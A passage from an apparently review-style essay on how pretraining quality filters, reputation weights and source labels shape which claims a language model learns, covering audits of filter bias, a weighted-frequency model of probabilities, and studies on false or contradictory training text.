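Newer filters also respond to style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages like Wikipedia articles, with instructions to preserve the information. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 out of 5, and about 6% of pages (7% in the paper's abstract) went from failing to passing, which is a large share given that the filter keeps less than a tenth of FineWeb.

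Scores from two similar classifiers changed more, and FineWeb-Edu's scores rose in all 26 subject areas. An automatic rewrite can drop or alter facts, so the figures are approximate, but presentation is the obvious explanation for such a consistent rise.

Some of the problem comes from the language-model ratings used to train FineWeb-Edu's classifier. When people rated 100 pages by the same criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of a model from the same family as the original rater. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on typical pages may be smaller.

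For a minority position, this means that presentation can decide whether an argument gets into the corpus.

### Occupations, topics and regions

School newspapers are a narrow sample. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites that have a page about their creators and used software to extract topics, occupations and countries from those pages. They then ran ten filters on another page from each site. Five compare the page with reference text, one applies simple rules about length, repetition and symbols, and four detect English.

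For the filters that give scores, they simulated a strict developer who keeps roughly the top 10% of pages and a lenient one who drops roughly the bottom 10%. If occupation made no difference, about 10% of each occupation's pages would stay in the strict case and about 10% would go in the lenient one. The results for four of the filters were far from that:

| Reference text | Kept most often by the strict developer | Dropped most often by the lenient developer |
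|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit (as for GPT-3) | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37% | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developers 43%, game designers 39% | Home inspectors 31%, residential property specialists 27% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites (as for LLaMA) | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30% | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |
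| Wikipedia | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33% | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% |

Quality filters favour some pages over others mainly because of their subject matter. Reddit users link to a lot of news and technology, and Wikipedia has many articles about musicians, so classifiers trained on those sources give high scores to pages on the same subjects. In a regression, topic generally had a stronger effect on these classifiers' scores than region or whether the site belonged to a person or an organisation. Pages by people in prestigious occupations also did slightly better. Individuals' pages survived more often than organisations' pages, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors.

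Region mattered most for the English detectors. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages contained names that the software mistook for another language, and others were bilingual. Asian pages still scored lowest on all four detectors after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length. A developer who filters for English can therefore lose English writing from much of the world before judging its quality.

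FineWeb-Edu also strongly favours certain subjects. In a sample of 50 million documents analysed in *CuraWeb* (2026), 19.0% were about science and 17.6% about health. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) copied FineWeb-Edu's mix of topics and formats without using its scores to choose individual pages. This alone produced up to 84% of the filter's improvement in benchmark results, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on judging which of two pages on the same subject is better. The same experiment worked considerably less well with DCLM's filter, so its scores must also reflect something about individual pages.

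In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) found that 13 of 16 filters were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. Their software identified the dialect in 0.03% of FineWeb's documents and only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's. These percentages are rough, because when native speakers checked a sample of texts from another corpus, fewer than half had identifiable features of the dialect. Two of the other three filters used Wikipedia as reference text, so a prestigious reference set doesn't always disadvantage a less prestigious dialect.

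### Filters for harmful text

Many developers also remove hateful, sexual or abusive text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested five filters meant for this and two GPT-3-style quality filters. They identified mentions of named people in samples from Common Crawl, looked up each person's gender and origin, and counted how many mentions each filter would remove. "Post-colonial" is their term for people from formerly colonised countries and for related minorities in the West, such as African Americans.

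| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
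| Resemblance to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Each of the five harm filters most often removed mentions of one of the two groups of women. The Shutterstock list consists largely of sexual terms, and among Western women the harm filters most often removed mentions of pornographic actors. The quality filters removed far more text overall and affected men more.

The quality filters were poor at removing harmful text. The OpenWebText-based filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those the harm filters had flagged, so flagged sentences made up a larger share of the text afterwards. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of the flagged ones (93.5% in another passage of the paper).

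*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, covers mentions of whole groups. Among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, the Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Two students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. That figure comes from only two readers and a sample that deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

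### Spam, copies and falsehood

Much of what filters discard is rubbish, which counts in their favour. Wettig and colleagues used simple rules and deduplication to cut 1.6 trillion tokens of web text to 200 billion before applying any quality classifier. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) sorted web documents by type and found that boilerplate, the text that sites repeat from page to page, was among the types with the largest share of low-quality documents. News and explanatory articles had the largest share of high-quality ones.

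Quality classifiers seem to help mainly by removing this kind of noise. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that an ideal classifier would give page *x* the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where the two probabilities describe how common such a page is in the reference text and in the unfiltered web text. Suppose recipes make up 10% of the reference text and 5% of the web text, while geology notes make up 1% and 0.1%. Recipes score 0.67 and geology notes score 0.91, although the reference text contains ten times as many recipes. A page can therefore do well without being typical of the reference text, provided it is much rarer on the ordinary web.

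Their experiments fit this account. Small models generally got better at school science questions as the filter kept fewer, higher-scoring pages. But with most of the reference sets, strict filtering made the models worse at predicting the reference text itself.

Models trained on filtered text answer more benchmark questions correctly. In Wettig and colleagues' tests, the average over nine benchmarks rose from 51.6% to 54.2% with FineWeb-Edu's filter and to 55.1% with DCLM's. Some such gains may come from leaked questions. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that DCLM's classifier put every sampled question from two popular benchmarks in the top 5% of a web corpus. Keeping only that 5% would make any leaked copies about 20 times as common in the training data.

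Nobody appears to have measured how much false text these filters remove. The closest evidence, the news comparison, gives little reason to expect that they remove much. Removing copies could help, since false stories often spread by copying, but accurate news agency reports also appear on hundreds of sites.

### From authors to viewpoints

These audits measured authors, topics, dialects and mentions of people. As of December 2026, no published audit appears to have measured which opinions, stances or scientific claims a pretraining filter removes. A 2026 review by Ziems and colleagues still cites the school newspaper study and AboutMe for what quality filters exclude. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues leave religion and political belief to future work. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tracked partisan sources in FineWeb over time, but did not compare them before and after a filter.

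Any claim that quality filters suppress minority positions therefore rests on an inference. It assumes that people who hold those positions write in a different style, or about different things, from everyone else, which is sometimes true. If patients notice a drug's side effect before researchers do, they will probably describe it in short first-person posts, which the GPT-3 filter scores low. Suppose such posts make up 10% of the pages on the drug and each scores 0.50, while every other page scores 0.57. GPT-3's rule would then cut the patients' share to 6.7%.

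The inference is much weaker for a professor who disputes a consensus in an academic paper, because the paper reads like the papers that defend the consensus. FineWeb-Edu's emphasis on science could even increase the amount of such dissent in a corpus.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) provides a little indirect evidence. It compares models trained on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu by their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Training on FineWeb-Edu lowered perplexity on scientific papers by 16%. It raised perplexity by 25% on Reddit posts, by 23% on C4, a general web corpus, and by 17% on text from a site in the "manosphere", a group of anti-feminist online communities. These figures suggest that the filter made the model worse at predicting informal web writing in general, with no sign of a special effect on that site's opinions.

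In the study by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, the two readers gave the loss of a political viewpoint as a reason to keep 54 of the 500 sentences. The paper's example accuses the Democratic Party of admitting foreigners to gain voters. None of the four pretraining filters flagged it, but all three guardrails did, which are separate models that screen what goes into and comes out of a finished assistant. Someone who saw only the assistant's answers might therefore blame the corpus for a missing viewpoint that the guardrails had removed.

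A direct audit would be fairly simple. Researchers could label pages about one dispute by the position each page takes, run the filter, and compare the share of pages it keeps for each position. They could then rewrite all the pages in the same style, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did, and repeat the test to help show whether any difference came from the positions themselves or from how their supporters write.

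## How weights on documents become a model's probabilities

Filters and data mixtures determine how often each claim appears during training. Training then turns those frequencies into the model's probabilities, and the arithmetic is simple in an idealised case.

### The weighted-frequency formula

Take a sentence that documents finish in different ways, such as "The main cause of the disease is". Call the opening words the context, *c*. If document *i* finishes the sentence with answer $a_i$, and training uses that document with weight $w_i$, the total penalty is

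$$L = -\sum_i w_i \log p(a_i \mid c)$$

Suppose there are only two answers, A and B, whose documents have total weights $W_A$ and $W_B$, and the model gives B a probability *p*. The penalty is then $-W_A \log(1-p) - W_B \log p$. It is lowest when $W_B/p = W_A/(1-p)$, which means $p = W_B/(W_A + W_B)$. The same reasoning works for any number of answers:

$$p(a \mid c) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,a_i = a} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

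A model minimises its average penalty by giving each answer a probability equal to that answer's weighted share of the text. If 90% of the weighted text supports A and 10% supports B, the average penalty is 0.325 when the model gives B 10%, 0.409 when it gives B 2%, and 0.693 when it gives B 50%, whether or not B is true.

Contexts rarely repeat word for word, so a model has to generalise from similar ones. A rough way to include this is a factor $k(c, c_i)$, between 0 and 1, for how much of what the model learns in context $c_i$ carries over to *c*:

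$$p(a \mid c) \approx \frac{\sum_{i:\,a_i = a} w_i\,k(c, c_i)}{\sum_i w_i\,k(c, c_i)}$$

Nobody can calculate *k* for a real model, but it still matters because the relevant share is the share among similar documents, and a label or style that identifies the source can change which documents count as similar.

Now suppose 900 documents support claim A, all from reputable publishers. Another 100 support claim B, 20 from reputable publishers and 80 from publishers with a low reputation. A developer could leave the corpus alone, give reputable text a weight of 3 and the rest 0.5, or remove the low-reputation text:

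| Treatment | Weight behind A | Weight behind B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Weights of 3 and 0.5 | 2,700 | 100 | 3.6% |
| Low-reputation text removed | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |

The weights improve calibration only if claims like B turn out to be right less than about 6.8% of the time, which is halfway between the unweighted model's 10% and the weighted model's 3.6%. If the minority is right in 2% of many disputes with these same numbers, the unweighted model's probability for the minority claim is 8 percentage points too high, and the weighted model's is only 1.6 points too high. If the minority is right in 15% of them, the unweighted model's probability is 5 points too low, and the weighted model's is 11.4 points too low.

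Even in the 2% world, weighting increases the squared error for each dispute in which the minority is right, from 0.81 to 0.93. The error for each of the other disputes falls from 0.01 to 0.001. Because these are 49 times as common, the average squared error, which is the Brier score, improves from 0.026 to 0.020. A developer can't tell from the corpus which of the two worlds applies, and would need a record of how often dissenters in real scientific disputes have been right.

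### Whether real models match frequencies

The formula describes a model with the lowest possible penalty, which real models do not reach. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* why base models might still come close. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but gets only 60% of them right. Lowering the probability of its most probable answer on those questions would reduce the penalty, and they argue that pretraining is likely to make such an easy improvement if the model can learn it. They proved that this kind of calibration is equivalent to having no such improvement left. Partial proofs and experiments support the proposal that base models reach this point, but it remains an assumption.

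Researchers tested the idea by sampling many answers to each question, grouping those with the same meaning, and taking the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models with between 0.5 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration was unreliable when the models reasoned step by step first, and instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically damaged it.

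These tests used questions with known answers, such as trivia and school mathematics, where most of the training text is probably right. But the penalty depends on how well the model predicts the text, so if the text is mostly wrong about something, a model that matches it will be confidently wrong too, even if it does well on trivia.

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) tested the effect of contradictory text by continuing to train existing models on biographies of invented people. For 1,000 of the people, the corpus held two biographies that differed in one detail, such as the university. They trained a comparison model on only one biography from each pair. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both models grew more certain of an answer through the middle layers. From layer 40, the comparison model became more certain still, while the model trained on both biographies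 became less certain and moved probability to competing answers. Three other models behaved similarly. Frequency matching predicts this result for an even split, but the experiment didn't test a split of 90 to 10.

Post-training can erase a minority view's share even if the base model had learned it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), researchers told a model to give one answer 70% of the time and another 30%, but it gave the first answer in all 200 trials. They also gave it personas and asked it real survey questions 50 times each. In 57 of 100 combinations of persona and question, it never varied its answer.

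*The One-Word Census* (2026) reports similar concentration in 105 models that answered in one word. On average, the most popular answer in a category took 63% of the responses. That share would have been 12% if the models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to each word's general frequency. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it supplied only 4 of 828 answers to a question about vegetables. So nobody can predict a finished assistant's answers by counting words in a corpus. This doesn't refute the formula, because a word's general frequency isn't its frequency as an answer to a particular question.

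### Counting documents and weighing evidence

Even a model that matches frequencies perfectly has not weighed the evidence. Suppose ten sources report on a question with two possible answers, nine favour A and one favours B. Each source is right 60% of the time, they make their mistakes independently, and nothing favoured either answer beforehand. Bayes' rule then gives the odds on A:

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \left(\frac{r}{1-r}\right)^{n_A - n_B}$$

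Here *r* is the chance that a source is right, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of sources on each side. With these figures the odds in favor of A are $1.5^8$, or about 26 to 1, so A's probability should be 96%. Frequency matching gives 90%.

If the nine sources all copied one report, there are only two independent pieces of evidence, one on each side, and A should get 50%. If the nine drew on three independent reports, A should get 69%. Frequency matching gives 90% in both cases, which is right for predicting text because nine tenths of the documents favour A. A model that discounted the copies would predict the documents less well and incur a higher penalty.

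Frequency matching therefore makes a model underconfident when sources are independent and overconfident when they copy one another. With nine independent sources against one, it gives the right probability only if each source is right 56.8% of the time. Copying matters even more when there are many documents. Treating 900 documents against 100 as independent would give odds of $1.5^{800}$ to 1, a number with 141 digits. Those odds are not credible, because authors who write about the same dispute read one another.

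The best argument for reputation weights also comes from pooling. When sources differ in quality, each one should add $\log(r/(1-r))$ to the total for its side, where $r$ is the fraction of the time it is right. A source that is right 90% of the time then counts for about 5.4 sources that are right 60% of the time. The weights of 3 and 0.5 in the example differ by a factor of six, which would suit sources that are right 92% and 60% of the time. But the formula should be applied once to each independent piece of evidence, while a training weight applies to every document. If 20 respected outlets rewrite one press release, the developer gives all 20 versions the higher weight. Deduplication removes near-identical copies but usually leaves rewritten ones.

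Finished models have trouble discounting repetition in a prompt as well. *Whose Facts Win?* reports that, in experiments with invented facts, repeating a claim could reverse a model's preference for one source over another. Prompting didn't correct this well enough, but a special round of training taught models to ignore repetition. Because the repetition was in the prompt, these experiments are only indirect evidence about pretraining.

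### Correct answers against consistent errors

Frequency matching doesn't account for how easily a model learns each answer. Correct answers might be easier to learn because they follow from the same rules, while mistakes can differ from one document to the next. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers.

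The main corpora contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a false one. In one corpus the errors were random, such as 2*x* + 11 instead of 2*x* + 15. In the other they were coherent, with the same false rule, such as expanding *a*(*b* + *c*) as *ab* + *c*, applied to every problem of a type. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on each corpus and measured how much probability they gave the correct solution.

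The main measure compares the correct solution with every error that the corpus generator could have produced. If a model gives the correct solution a probability of $p_0$ and the *n* possible errors probabilities of $p_1$ to $p_n$, the correct solution's share is

$$S = \frac{p_0}{p_0 + p_1 + \dots + p_n}$$

Each problem appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, so a model that only matches frequencies scores 50%. Earlier work mostly used pairwise tests, which compare the correct answer with a single error. The table gives both measures for random errors. For coherent errors, it gives the share on problems where the true and false solutions are equally long, because shorter solutions tend to get more probability.

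| Parameters | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Random errors: share against the one error in the corpus | Random errors: pairwise comparisons won | Coherent errors: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 49.3% |

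At 86 million parameters, the correct solution had a modest advantage over random errors, nine points above the 50% that frequency alone would give. A second corpus with a different generator gave 59.4%. The smaller models scored below 50%, partly because they assigned probability to wrong answers that appeared nowhere in the corpus. Even on a related corpus with no errors, the smallest model gave the correct answer only 64.1%. Against the coherent false rules, the correct solution had no advantage at any model size.

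Pairwise tests overstate the correct answer's advantage because they compare it with only one error at a time. The problems had 12 possible random errors on average. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and, unable to tell which error will appear, spreads the other 50% evenly over the 12 errors. Each error gets about 4%, so the correct answer is far more probable than any single error, even though it is only as probable as all the errors combined. At 86 million parameters, the pairwise measures overstated the advantage by a factor of three to four.

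Krestnikov confirmed this by varying the number of false rules. Going from one rule to two raised the smallest model's pairwise score from 47% to 79%, while the share against all errors stayed at about 48%. An earlier version of the paper used that jump as its main evidence that models prefer simpler explanations, and Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim.

Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, behaved the same way on new problems. Correct answers received 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against a coherent rule. In a third version, the false answers varied from problem to problem, but one digit in the problem determined which error appeared, so the model could learn the pattern. The correct share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%. The saved results are not enough to tell whether the models shifted towards the false answers or simply became less sure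 of the correct ones. Against the specific error that the digit determined, the correct answer still received about 65% at 474 million parameters.

Consistency alone doesn't always protect an error. In one unexplained exception, a single false rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution, and the correct answer got 55.6% at 86 million parameters.

Krestnikov also varied the frequencies. When a coherent false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the false answer won 72% of pairwise comparisons in the smallest model, and when the rule supplied 80%, it won 90%. These are win rates, not probabilities, and the pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one false answer. Scattered errors had less effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, the model with 86 million parameters gave the correct one 36.1% of the probability, well above its 20% share of the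 text.

A mistaken consensus is more like a coherent rule than a set of random errors, because textbooks, guidelines and news reports repeat the same wrong answer and often the same reasons for it. If Krestnikov's results carry over, a model trained on such documents would give a correct minority roughly its weighted share of the probability, with little or no extra for being correct. Critics of a correct consensus often disagree with one another, so a model might give them slightly less than their share even without reputation weighting. Weights that favour established publishers would then be most dangerous when those publishers share an error, because that is where training does the least to correct it.

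The results may not carry over. The models were far smaller than commercial ones, and a similar model with 413 million parameters but an older design answered correctly only 51.2% of the time against random errors. Also, a model that has learned the rules of mathematics can derive the right answer, but the cause of a disease outbreak or a war doesn't follow from a rule.

Krestnikov also tried Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing names consistently so that every "France" became "Japan". The models favoured the original paragraph in 46% to 49% of comparisons, again showing no advantage for the truth. The matching test with random replacements had too many possible errors to score properly. Krestnikov leaves open what happens when real bodies of knowledge compete.

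### How much false text changes an answer

A model that has already learned an answer may need more training text to change it than an untrained model would need to learn a new one. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 well-established facts. They wrote each fact and a plausible false alternative in several styles, including news, forum posts and academic prose, and varied the share of false versions. One false alternative was that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck.

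When 10% of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. The rate was 27% to 33% with 50% false text and over 55% with 90% or more, peaking at about 64% in the largest model. (The paper's abstract gives over 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100%, which doesn't match its results section.) Another 25% to 35% of answers were typically ambiguous at every level. Excluding those, very roughly 10% of answers were false when 10% of the text was false, and 40% when 50% was. The models therefore came fairly close to matching the frequency of false text, even though they had presumably learned the correct facts in their original pretraining.

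The models' answers on single facts did not change as smoothly as the averages suggest. They tended to stay the same for a long stretch of training and then flip abruptly. More false text mostly replaced correct answers with false ones without making the models more hesitant, so the wording of an answer would give a user little warning. The extra training also covered only these facts, whereas text on any one dispute is a tiny part of an ordinary pretraining corpus.

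The effect of false text also depends on how the model is questioned. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per fact, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and compared them with models trained on the true versions. In direct tests, the models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. Tian and Rizoiu also asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and used a fixed rule to pick one of eight cities from the replies. False picks were only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more common than after training on the true statements. What the models learned from one kind of sentence carried over only weakly to another.

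They also used real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, which claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 over fires they had allegedly lit deliberately. The researchers mixed 100 misleading passages into neutral text, where they made up 1.76% of the tokens. The resulting models mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Some answers dropped the inflated number but still described the arrests, so a test that only checked for the number would have missed them.

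### What is true and what sounds true

A correct minority claim often sounds false, because most of what people write on the subject contradicts it. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether base models can distinguish being true from sounding true. They used OLMo 3, whose developers have released its training data and many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

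Each prompt began with labeled examples in which truth and plausibility agree, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, labeled "False". These examples fit two possible tasks, judging what is true and judging what sounds true. The prompt ended with a claim for which the two tasks give different answers. This was either a surprising truth, such as that silver conducts electricity better than copper or that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, or a common misconception, such as that frogs are reptiles. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to "True" and "False" for 287 surprising truths and 277 misconceptions.

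The models repeatedly switched between following what is true and following what sounds true, even after training on trillions of tokens. They also switched back and forth in the study's other tests. In one, the examples were sums whose answers went up by one each time, and the model had to do the next sum instead of continuing the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter model got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout pretraining.

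Wen and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the swings between checkpoints. A single further training step barely changed the results, and averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. They suspect that general and shallow methods compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data affects which prevails. This is still a conjecture for the truth test. The training data came in random order, so the mixture was essentially the same at every checkpoint.

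This makes reputation weights harder to test. If researchers trained one model with reputation weights and one without, and compared only the final versions, they could mistake a chance swing for an effect of the weights. A fair comparison would use many checkpoints from each model. The claims in this test also have settled answers, and many surprising truths appear often in quizzes, so a model may have seen them stated correctly many times. Unpopular scientific hypotheses are rarely repeated as often.

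### Rarely mentioned facts

The formula also fails when a claim is so rare that the model doesn't learn it. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mixture of ordinary web text and biographies of invented people, then tested whether the models could recall details such as a birthplace. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the details when biographies made up 30% or less of the mixture. At 40%, it recalled about 80% of them.

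Longer training didn't help much. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters was trained on each one about 3,000 times and still scored close to zero. Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A model gets the lowest total penalty by storing whatever reduces the penalty most per unit of capacity. Below some frequency, a fact reduces it less than general patterns in web text do, so the model doesn't store the fact.

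They derived a threshold frequency that falls as the number of parameters, *M*, rises:

$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

Here *α* describes how quickly the penalty on web text falls as models grow. In their experiment the whole exponent was 1.15, close to the predicted 1.28, which means a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times rarer. They found a similar pattern in published models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often the web mentions a subject.

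A reputation weight can therefore have a sudden effect on an obscure dispute. In the earlier example, removing low-reputation text cuts the documents that support B from 100 to 20. Unless the whole corpus shrinks by at least the same proportion, B then makes up a smaller share of the training text. If that share falls below the threshold, the model may learn nothing about B, instead of giving B the 2.2% probability that the formula predicts. By the same reasoning, a small model would probably learn A first, since A helps it predict 900 documents and B only 100. Gu and colleagues didn't test this, because their biographies never contradicted one another.

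One of their remedies was to remove some of the biographies so that each remaining one appeared more often. At mixing shares where the 410-million-parameter model had learned almost nothing from the full set of 1.28 million, it reached about 40% accuracy when they kept 56% of the biographies, but nearly zero when they kept 62.5%. Another remedy was to add short summaries of the key facts. When these amounted to 30% of the original tokens in a set of real Wikipedia biographies, the model learned about 20 times as many facts. A dissenting view that appears in a few long papers might likewise need short restatements before a model learns it.

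*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) comes closer to real disputes. It tests 32 models on 1,094 questions about obscure subjects on which sources disagree. Most developers don't disclose their training data, so the benchmark uses a public corpus to estimate how often each claim appeared in training. It can show that models' answers vary with a claim's frequency in that corpus, but not that the frequency caused the variation.

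## How models learn which sources to trust

Developers choose the weights described so far. A model can also learn more from some sources than from others when its developers treat every document alike. Web pages contain clues to their origin, such as a site's name or house style, and pages from some origins are more useful for predicting the rest of the corpus. Training favours whatever improves prediction, so a model can learn to use those clues even if nobody has rated the publishers.

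### Random tags that came to mark reliability

The clearest demonstration comes from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They further trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people, most of them hidden behind random aliases. A definition began with a tag and linked an alias to a person, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the tag and "xyz" the alias. The tags were random strings, so they initially meant nothing to the model.

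1. The researchers trained the model on definitions together with questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers. If a definition said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "Queen". Definitions with the other tag never agreed. One might say that abc was Socrates, while the answers had abc living in the UK.
2. They then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, using the same two tags. This time there were no questions, so only the tag hinted at whether a definition was right.
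3. Finally, they tested the model with questions about the new aliases.

The model answered questions better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. It predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference was in how much it used them to answer other questions. The gap was small but consistent across 20 runs with fresh tags. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how much the model learned from later text.

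They also varied how often the tags were right. When a tag was right only half the time, the model ignored it. In another test, the good tag was right for 95% of aliases and the bad tag was wrong for 95%. The model absorbed the good tag's false definitions more than the bad tag's true ones, even though the training answers contradicted the false definitions. If the same happens with real publishers, a correct claim from a source with a poor record could affect a model less than an error from a source with a good record.

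A source counts as reliable here if its statements agree with the rest of the training data. In the experiment, agreeing with the data meant being right, because the answers defined who each alias was. In a real dispute, a journal that printed a correct minority view while everyone else printed the consensus would count as unreliable, and a model might then learn less from its other articles too. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn of a related danger, that widely repeated conspiracy theories could make a bad source look consistent.

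The effect became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size, partly because the test needs a model that already knows, for example, that Socrates did not live in the UK. A toy version with numbers instead of people, trained from scratch, also showed the effect, though weakly. The researchers could not explain one result. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did worse on definitions with the unreliable tag than on those with a brand-new tag, but it also did worse on those with the reliable tag.

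### Why a tag changes what a model absorbs

One possible mechanism involves gradients, the changes that each example would make to the model's parameters. If the model takes a small training step of size $\eta$ on a definition *d*, the penalty on a related question *q* changes by roughly

$$\Delta L_q \approx -\eta \, g_d \cdot g_q$$

where $g_d$ and $g_q$ are the two gradients. When they point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. When they are at right angles, the model can memorise the definition without getting any better at the question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that gradients for reliably tagged definitions were more closely aligned with those for the matching questions, even before the model had trained on those definitions. In terms of the weighted-frequency formula, the tag changes *k*, the factor for how much carries over from one context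 to another.

The model might also store each definition with its tag and use the tag when answering. The evidence is mostly against this. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity could not identify which tag an alias's definition had carried. Krasheninnikov and colleagues still think a subtler version is plausible, in which the model retrieves definitions only from where it stores the reliably tagged ones.

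A discount of this kind would add to any weights the developer applies. In the earlier example, 900 documents support claim A and 100 support claim B, 80 of them from publishers with a low reputation. Suppose the model learns half as much from those 80 as from the others. Without weighting, B's probability then falls from 10% to 6.3%. With the developer's weights of 3 and 0.5, it falls to 2.9% instead of 3.6%. The factor of a half is invented, and nobody has measured it for real publishers. But a developer who set weights to match publishers' true reliability could discount the unreliable ones too heavily, because the model might already have applied part of the discount.

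### Labels and rarely repeated facts

Labels can also affect whether a model learns a fact. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people. One eighth of the text described people who each appeared 100 times. The rest was junk, drawn from a pool of 100 million people, most of whom appeared at most once. The junk cut the useful knowledge stored per parameter by a factor of up to 20.

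Adding one special token before every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of two. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this token to the domain name "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph. They conclude that a model trained with domain names could learn on its own which sites are rich in knowledge.

However, the junk biographies were as true as the useful ones; they were just not repeated. Junk that repeatedly described the same 1,000 people did no harm. The token therefore marked text whose facts recur, whether or not they are correct. By that standard, a site that repeats what hundreds of others print looks more useful than the only site to report a new finding.

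### Web addresses in pretraining

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested source labels on real web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. Their metadata conditioning method, MeCo, puts the site's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document during the first 90% of training. The model learns to predict only the document's text, not the domain name. The last 10% of training uses plain documents so that the finished model can work without domain names. Without this final phase, the average benchmark score was 50.3%, compared with 56.7% for the full method.

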